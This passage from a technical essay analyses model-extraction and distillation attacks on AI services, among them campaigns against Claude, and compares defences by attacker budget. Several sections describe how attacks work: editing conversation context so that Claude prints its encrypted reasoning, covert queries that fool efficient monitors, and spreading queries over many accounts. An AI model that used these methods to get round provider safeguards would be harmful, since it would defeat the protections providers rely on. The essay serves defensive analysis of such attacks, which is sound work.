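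The conversion to tokens is also very uncertain. In agentic work, the attacker may send most of the text in an exchange, such as program files, and Claude's reply may be short. If the agencies' figure of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges is roughly accurate, an exchange averages closer to 1,000 tokens than 10,000. Alibaba's total would then be about 150 billion tokens, and the replies would contain at most 2.5 trillion bits.

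Even the lower figure is large by the standards of fine-tuning. Lambert says that the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and that making it ten times larger would be reasonable.

### How much the copying helped

In February, Anthropic argued that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

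Several independent writers think these claims go too far. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the data collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted it was a crucial factor in their abilities. He noted that researchers have often found that a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so turning answers into a better model is itself a research problem.

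*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, accepts that answers from the best models give a student model a good and fairly cheap start in reasoning. But it argues that they are not the main driver of progress at Chinese companies and that losing them would not slow those companies much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that the loss would be only a temporary setback for some of them.

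The September figures weaken part of Lambert's case, since DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February. But a count of exchanges does not measure their effect. The most direct evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the extracted answers and one without. Anthropic says it found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, and it probably differs between skills.

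Several companies that could have trained a model independently apparently went to great trouble to extract one. The argument that such companies would not bother therefore fails, even if extraction brought them only a modest benefit.

### Rich and short of computing power at the same time

A defender of the argument could reply that the Chinese companies do lack computing power, because the United States restricts their access to advanced chips. Lambert's explanation supports this. He describes spending money on another company's API as a shortcut to more compute for a company with more money than chips, and much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a related reason for followers to copy. Many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, so a rival with less cannot count on overtaking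 them through its own innovations.

This reply changes the meaning of "limited". Alibaba may have fewer chips than Google, but it trains competitive language models and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Its t exceeds what almost any extraction paper allows the attacker. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese companies rely on distillation more than big technology companies do, but the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured came from a big technology company.

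Companies that can buy chips do this too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. xAI operates some of the world's largest AI data centres. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its Inkling model from scratch but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and allows such use, so this was not an attack, but it shows that a company able to train a model independently may still prefer to use another company's model for part of the training.

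More computing power can strengthen the motive to extract. Anthropic notes that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, since a large model has to be trained on the answers. Lambert adds that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes. Another model's attempts cannot replace the model's own, which take up most of the computing in that stage. The extracted answers give the model a better starting point, and a company with a lot of computing power can do more with it afterwards, so queries and computing power are complements as well as substitutes.

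The independent-training argument is more persuasive when it accounts for open models, since a thief's alternative to extraction is usually to download a strong open model, not to train one from scratch. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects the best open models to remove much of the need for answers from Claude or GPT. If so, a thief has reason to extract a closed model only for the abilities that open models lack, which are the ones a frontier provider most wants to protect. Theft may be unlikely for a provider whose model is no better than a free one, but that would be true however much computing power the attacker had.

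### The price of an answer

The remaining premise, that queries are expensive, depends on what the attacker would otherwise pay. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens and an exchange has 10,000 tokens, each exchange costs 10 cents, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million. Paying people one dollar per answer would cost ten times as much, and few experts would accept that rate for writing a long program.

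Attackers may also pay less than the official price. Anthropic reports that much of the access came through accounts opened with stolen cards or stolen keys, and that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A company that only bought transcripts would send the provider no queries but could still train on millions of answers. In a threat model, q therefore has to count every answer the attacker obtains, including answers to other people's questions.

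Shafran and colleagues found that queries remain expensive compared with labels for photographs. A thief has no reason to run the largest complete hard-label attack, which would cost $10.6 million and extract a network that anyone with suitable data could train on a laptop.

### Attackers graded by budget

Since motive is a poor guide to an attacker's resources, a provider can instead choose which budgets to defend against. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, did this for a related problem, the theft of a model's files, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They graded theft operations into five levels, each with a typical number of people, a length of time and a maximum budget.

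RAND's levels do not include q or t, but their budgets suggest rough values for both. The table uses prices of 10 cents per exchange with a language model and $0.0001 per query to a small classifier. For computing, it assumes a rented graphics processor that costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Each column shows what the attacker could buy by spending the whole budget on that item.

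| RAND's level | Budget, up to | q for a language model | q for a small classifier | t in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an amateur working for days | $1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 2<sup>69</sup> |
| 2: a professional working for weeks | $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 2<sup>73</sup> |
| 3: ten professionals working for months | $1 million | 10 million | 10 billion | 2<sup>79</sup> |
| 4: a hundred specialists working for a year | $10 million | 100 million | 100 billion | 2<sup>83</sup> |
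| 5: a thousand experts working for years | $1 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 2<sup>89</sup> |

An amateur can afford the largest budget in the comparison of attacks on language models, and enough queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier without any images. The complete hard-label attack on a network with four hidden layers costs $530,000, which requires the third level's budget of up to $1 million. At 10 cents per exchange, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would together cost about $1.7 million, which exceeds that limit. Alibaba's campaign would cost 50% more than the fourth level allows.

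The budget grows a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest, which adds only 20 to the exponent of t. Even the attacker with a billion dollars falls short of the 2<sup>128</sup> steps needed to search for an AES key by a factor of about 500 billion. But an amateur could pay many times over for the calculation that found the signs of 2,048 neurons, which took about 2<sup>51</sup> processor cycles. The exact value assumed for t therefore matters less than whether the best attack takes a polynomial or an exponential number of steps. The assumed level of q matters more, because each higher level can make another practical attack possible.

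The budgets can understate an attacker's computing power and overstate the number of queries it could make. They cover the cost of one operation and leave out what the attacker already owns, so a company with its own data centres might spend $10 million on queries and use far more computing power than the fourth row shows. At the top of the scale, 10 billion exchanges would be 66 times Alibaba's total, an enormous amount of traffic for a provider to overlook. RAND designed its highest level for governments that can plant staff inside a company or compromise its suppliers, and an attacker who can do that might take the model file instead of querying the model.

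## Which defences rely on limits to computing power

A low enough query cap works however large the attacker's computing budget t is. Encryption relies on t being too small to find the key, but it needs no limit on the query budget q. Most other defences need some limit on both t and q, and one of them also depends on the provider's own computing power.

### Monitoring queries

Many defences examine the inputs a customer sends and cut off anyone who seems to be extracting the model. PRADA, an early example, assumes that honest queries follow a bell-shaped distribution and that an attacker's queries lie unusually close together. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) notes that PRADA does not work against attackers who send only natural photographs.

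Ari Karchmer studied such monitors in general in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). These monitors analyse the distribution of a client's queries. A monitor is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients and stops them from reverse engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can be complete by never intervening or sound by blocking everybody.

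There is a simple argument that a monitor with both properties could give provable security:

1. Honest clients send inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the photographs that customers happen to have.
2. The monitor cuts off any client whose queries don't look like independent draws from that distribution.
3. An attacker who wants to keep access must therefore send ordinary-looking queries, and learns only what anyone could learn from random examples.
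4. If no efficient algorithm can learn the victim model from random examples, the attacker fails.

The fourth step requires learning to be hard for a typical victim model as well as for the worst one, so Karchmer uses average-case assumptions. Noisy parity, the odd-or-even puzzle with some wrong answers, is believed to be hard to learn from random inputs. An attacker who can choose inputs finds the secret easily by testing one bit at a time and repeating each test. A monitor that restricted the attacker to random inputs could therefore turn an easy problem into one believed to be hard.

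The argument fails at the fourth step against an unbounded adversary, who can send ordinary queries and then search for a model that fits the answers. For example, there are about 2<sup>1287</sup> decision trees with 100 tests on 1,000 yes-or-no features. By the earlier bound for random examples, about 90,000 queries are enough for a 99% chance of copying any one of them with 99% fidelity. The monitor cannot stop this attacker without also stopping every customer who sends 90,000 queries.

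The fourth step is doubtful even for bounded attackers if the victim is an ordinary model trained on typical data. The 250-query attack on CIFAR-10 used randomly chosen images of the kind the model was built to classify, so a monitor would have had no basis for flagging them.

### Why an efficient monitor can be fooled

The third step has a different weakness, in that the monitor can check only whether queries look like random draws, and a program with limited computing time cannot detect every difference. Karchmer's main theorem relies on this limit. Suppose that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute the victim model, and that the monitor runs efficiently and satisfies a basic form of completeness. Then, if the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption holds, the monitor is not sound.

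Under that assumption, noisy parity is hard to solve from random examples even for algorithms that take far more than polynomial time. "Subexponential" refers to running times such as 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup>, where n is the number of bits and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, an algorithm with this running time would take 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

The proof relies on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting as one where a learner can query an unknown function on chosen inputs while an adversary reads every query and answer. The learner must succeed without the adversary gaining anything beyond what it could efficiently extract from random examples. The definition therefore requires a simulator, an efficient program that is given only random examples and produces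 fake records of the queries and answers. No efficient observer can be able to tell the fake records from real ones.

Suppose a monitor lets honest clients through 99% of the time. No efficient program can tell a covert learner's queries from honest ones, and the monitor is an efficient program, so it must let the covert learner through at almost the same rate. If it let through only half of the covert learners, it would be detecting a difference between the two kinds of queries, which the assumption rules out. The covert learner then uses the answers to learn the decision tree, so the monitor does not stop the extraction.

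The attacker in this theorem needs only polynomial time, and the limit that matters is the one on the monitor's computing power. With unlimited computing power, a monitor could find the hidden structure in the queries and block them, but a provider that bought a thousand times as many processors would still fall far short of 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Keeping the monitor's rules secret would not help either, because the attacker doesn't need to know them or adjust to the monitor's reactions.

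The theorem covers a narrow class of models. Karchmer also extends covert learning to inputs whose features are independent but unevenly distributed, though only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of features (about 10 out of 1,000). Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a monitor for a photograph service might reject covert queries because they don't look like photographs. The theorem does not rule this out, and it does not cover monitors that use other evidence, such as payment details. But it does rule out a general proof that monitoring queries is enough, even for models as simple as small decision trees.

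### Hiding from an observer with unlimited computing power

Covert learning in its original form requires a hardness assumption and an observer with limited computing power. Anand and colleagues point out that both are unavoidable. If random examples were enough to learn the function efficiently, the learner could just ask for them and would have no special queries to hide.

Their 2025 paper removes the assumption by changing the setting. It distinguishes between hiding the strategy behind the queries and hiding the function being learned. For hiding the function, it gives a non-quantum example using parity on n bits, this time without noise. The learner collects n − k independent random examples in public, which leaves 2<sup>k</sup> possible secrets, and then uses a private source of statistics to find the right one. With n = 100 and k = 20, an observer who sees the 80 public examples has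 about one chance in a million of guessing the secret, even with unlimited t. The learner needs about a million private statistical queries to find it.

Most of the results concern quantum data. In one protocol, the learner turns its questions about a quantum state into randomised measurements that reveal almost nothing about the questions, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. Other protocols instead assume that the observer's physical abilities are limited, for instance that it cannot attach extra quantum systems to what it intercepts.

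An attacker at an ordinary API cannot use these protocols in their current form. The target-hiding ones need a private source of information about the function, which the attacker lacks when every answer comes from the provider. Most of the others need quantum data. The work shows that covertness can rest on counting arguments instead of computational hardness, but it doesn't extend Karchmer's theorem to a monitor with unlimited computing power.

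### Making the attacker compute for each answer

A provider can also increase the computation needed to obtain answers by using proof of work, which requires a customer to solve a computational puzzle before reading the model's answer. Dziedzic and colleagues use HashCash, which was designed to deter junk email. The server sends a string, and the customer looks for a suffix that makes the hash (a scrambled digest) of the combined string begin with k zero bits. This takes 2<sup>k</sup> tries on average, but the server can check a solution by computing a single hash.

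The puzzles become harder for customers whose queries reveal more. To estimate this, the provider splits its training data among many "teacher" models and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about any one teacher's data. If they are divided, it reveals more. The calculation uses the probability that adding random noise to the votes would change the winner, which the paper expresses as

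$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne i^*} \mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class i, $i^*$ is the winning class, σ is the scale of the noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from 0. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, the formula gives practically zero for a unanimous vote and 0.24 for a vote of 130 to 120.

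The provider adds up these privacy costs for each customer and compares the total with the amount expected from an honest customer who has sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The measure comes from privacy research, so it tracks how much the answers reveal about the training data. This is only a proxy for how much they help someone copy the model.

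The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The honest customer sends random images of the right kind, and the last column shows how accurate a copy trained on the answers would be.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| MixMatch attacker with suitable images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
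| Attacker with images from another dataset | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with no images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the third user's queries take 174 times as long, but the most successful attacker, who used MixMatch, had to do no more computation than an honest customer. This attacker sends the same kind of images as a customer, so the provider cannot distinguish the two users by their queries. The other attackers have to do more computation because their inputs are unusual, and the teacher models give conflicting predictions for them.

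Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Some chose the queries on which the model was most certain, which lowered their privacy cost but usually produced a worse copy. Others knew the exact privacy cost of every query in advance, but this helped them little because ordinary images all had about the same privacy cost.

These delays are trivial for a well-resourced attacker. In the test, the puzzles added about 730 hours to the attack without images. A thousand processors in parallel would do this work in 44 minutes. At $2 per processor-hour, the puzzles would cost $1,460, while the 20 million queries would cost $2,000 at the $0.0001 price used earlier.

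Even that overstates the cost. According to the paper, a puzzle with 28 zero bits, which needs 268 million tries on average, could take as long as 511 seconds. That implies about half a million hashes a second, so the whole attack would take roughly 1.4 trillion hashes. A graphics processor that computes ten billion hashes a second would compute them in less than three minutes, for about eight cents.

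Making the puzzles harder would also burden the provider's customers. If an honest customer had to do only a thousandth as much work as an attacker, puzzles hard enough to use up the billion-dollar budget of RAND's highest level would cost each customer a million dollars. Proof of work can deter an attacker whose t is similar to a customer's, but not one whose t is a million times larger. If t is unlimited, the puzzles have no effect, and only the price of the queries and any cap on q still limit the attacker.

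The defence also keeps a separate total for each customer, so an attacker can keep every total low by using many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty from the current query alone, so that the number of accounts would not matter, but they left this for future work. Under that scheme, an honest customer who sent one ambiguous photograph would get a hard puzzle.

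### Changing the answers

Defences that alter a model's answers have a problem that does not depend on t. If the provider alters answers in the same way for everybody, an attacker can copy the altered service, and a perfect copy is as useful as what customers pay for. Such a defence can lower the value of a copy only if the altered answers are harder to learn from than to use, or if customers accept worse answers.

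Antidistillation sampling makes a language model favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on its replies. It uses a small stand-in student to predict which tokens those are. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and that of the teacher, the model that customers use, by 20%. Libon and colleagues found that this result assumed an attacker who did almost nothing with the data. Deleting repetitive passages before training, which requires no queries and hardly any computing, made the student considerably more accurate.

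More queries reduced the effect further. At the three mildest settings tested, an attacker averaging two queries per prompt recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the defence. Stronger settings made the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers would also have to repeat their queries. Libon and colleagues calculated how many attempts a customer would need, on average, to get a correct answer. At the stronger settings, an attacker with that many queries per prompt recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Capping q to block such an attacker would also prevent customers from getting correct answers.

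As with wrong labels, an attacker can average out independent noise in numerical answers by repeating queries, but cannot remove an error that is the same every time. Such an error also affects customers. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical framework for measuring the quality of attacks and defences, analyses this trade-off between a model's usefulness and its protection. It emphasises that a good defence adapts how it alters answers to the queries it receives.

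A provider can use a pseudorandom function with a secret key to make errors that look random but stay the same when a query is repeated. For example, a service that sorts photographs into two classes could use such a function to choose 10% of inputs to label wrongly. An attacker with bounded computing power cannot predict which labels are wrong, but can still train a copy on many similar photographs, most of which have the right label.

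An unbounded adversary would search through every combination of model and key. A wrong key would soon contradict the recorded answers because it would put the errors in the wrong places. A 128-bit key increases the bound for random examples by only about 9,000 queries at ε = 0.01. Once the adversary knew the key, it could correct all the errors and have a more accurate model than the one sold to customers. The key's added protection therefore depends entirely on limits to t.

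ModelGuard, a defence published in 2024, takes an information-theoretic approach. It is aimed at adaptive attackers, who know that the provider has altered the scores and try to undo the changes. Let y be the model's true scores and $\tilde{y}$ the scores that the provider returns. A defence of this kind can be expressed as the problem

$$\min\; I(y;\tilde{y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\tilde{y}\rVert_1 \le d,$$

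where I is mutual information, the double bars add up the changes to all the scores, and d is the largest average change that the provider will impose on its customers.

For example, the server could return 0.70 for whichever label scores highest and 0.10 for each of the other three. Each answer then carries at most two bits, because there are only four possible answers. The photograph with the scores cat 0.60, fox 0.20, dog 0.15 and hare 0.05 would get 0.70 for cat and 0.10 for each of the others. The customer still gets the right label, but the scores are off by a total of 0.30 and no longer show how close fox came to cat.

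In experiments, ModelGuard protected models against adaptive attacks significantly better than earlier defences did, with less loss of usefulness. Part of this protection holds even if t is unlimited. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on $\tilde{y}$ can increase the information it contains about y. An unbounded adversary therefore cannot recover details that the provider removed from the scores, unless other queries or prior knowledge reveal them.

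But the guarantee protects the scores rather than the model the attacker wants. In the illustration, the server still reveals the hard label. Hiding the other scores raises the minimum number of queries needed for an exact copy but doesn't make copying impossible. It may do little to stop an attacker, since Shafran and colleagues' copies were almost as accurate when trained on labels alone.

The same caution applies to any figure from the *Model Privacy* approach. A measure of a defence that assumes a particular way of fitting the copy may not hold against an unbounded adversary, who can try every way. A limit on what the answers contain holds against such an adversary, but how much they reveal in total still depends on the attacker's query budget, q.

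### Withholding the reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic announced defences against the distillation campaigns it had reported earlier that year. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they focus on the reasoning Claude writes before a reply, which the company considers the most valuable training data for distillers. Restricting access to this reasoning reduces the information in each answer. The company also tries to reduce q by finding and banning the accounts involved.

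Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with their next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's developer help page, *Preserved thinking*, explains that attackers had got Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for an attacker to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

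At first, the rule against editing the context applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. Older accounts can still edit the context on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every account.

A two-stage classifier also screens for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. Since 24 September, the company has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost the attacker money.

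Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut the reasoning tokens harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. If the same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would still remain. The upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in the February report.

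The estimate is Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek notes that no independent audit has confirmed it. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the count might also fall if attackers learned to avoid detection. The false-positive rate measures how often the classifier blocks honest users, not how many attackers it misses. A fall in extraction from Claude also doesn't show whether the attackers moved to another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new measures.

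It is also hard to tell how much the reduction hurts a rival's model. The attackers can still train on final replies, including working programs and the steps of agentic tasks, and they may have collected reasoning before the change.

These defences also affect honest customers. A false-positive rate of 0.1%, if it counts requests, would mean up to a million rejected requests in every billion legitimate ones. Some developers have had to change software that summarises old messages or adds tools during a conversation. Anthropic warns that dropping the affected blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which customers pay for. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from suspected distillers.

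These measures depend on t partly because the encryption is secure only against an attacker with limited computing power. An attacker with unlimited t could search for the key and read the reasoning in every block it had received, without asking Claude to print anything. With a strong cipher and a 128-bit key, this search is impractical even for RAND's billion-dollar attacker. A provider could avoid relying on this limit by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and sending the customer only a random reference number. No amount of computing could then extract the text from the number, though the final reply might still reveal some of it.

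The classifier and the bans depend on the provider recognising extraction, not on the attacker having little computing power. Recognising extraction is also the difficulty with Karchmer's monitors. His theorem doesn't directly apply to Anthropic's defences, because the classifier looks for requests about hidden reasoning and investigators connect accounts through signals such as payment methods. An attacker who only wanted final replies to ordinary questions would give the classifier much less to detect. B4B, the noise-based defence for encoders described earlier, also has difficulty with attackers who resemble customers.

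The table compares the defences, with a query cap as a reference. For defences listed as requiring no limit on t, the provider must still keep q below what the attacker's goal requires.

| Defence | What it needs of q | What it needs of t | What remains if t is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query cap | Total over all accounts stays below the minimum for the attacker's goal | Nothing | The full guarantee |
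| Query monitoring | No fixed limit if learning from ordinary examples is hard | Attacker cannot learn from ordinary examples; monitor can compute enough to spot disguised queries | Only a cap on ordinary-looking queries |
| Proof of work | Attacker needs many or unusual queries and cannot split them among accounts | Puzzles use up a meaningful share of the attacker's budget | The price of queries and any cap on them |
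| Independent noise | Too small to average out the noise | Nothing | A higher minimum number of queries |
| Repeatable errors with a secret key | Too small to learn the model despite the errors | Too small to find the key | Only a cap low enough to leave the model and key undetermined |
| Less information in the scores (ModelGuard) | Too small to copy the model from what the answers still reveal | Nothing for the limit on information | The limit on information about the scores, but labels still help the attacker |
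| Encrypted reasoning | No limit | Too small to find the key | No secrecy for blocks the attacker has received |
| Reasoning kept on the server | Too small to copy the model from replies alone | Nothing | Secrecy for whatever the replies do not reveal |
| Classifiers and account bans | Detection keeps the total low | Nothing directly, but the provider must recognise extraction | A lower q if detection still works |
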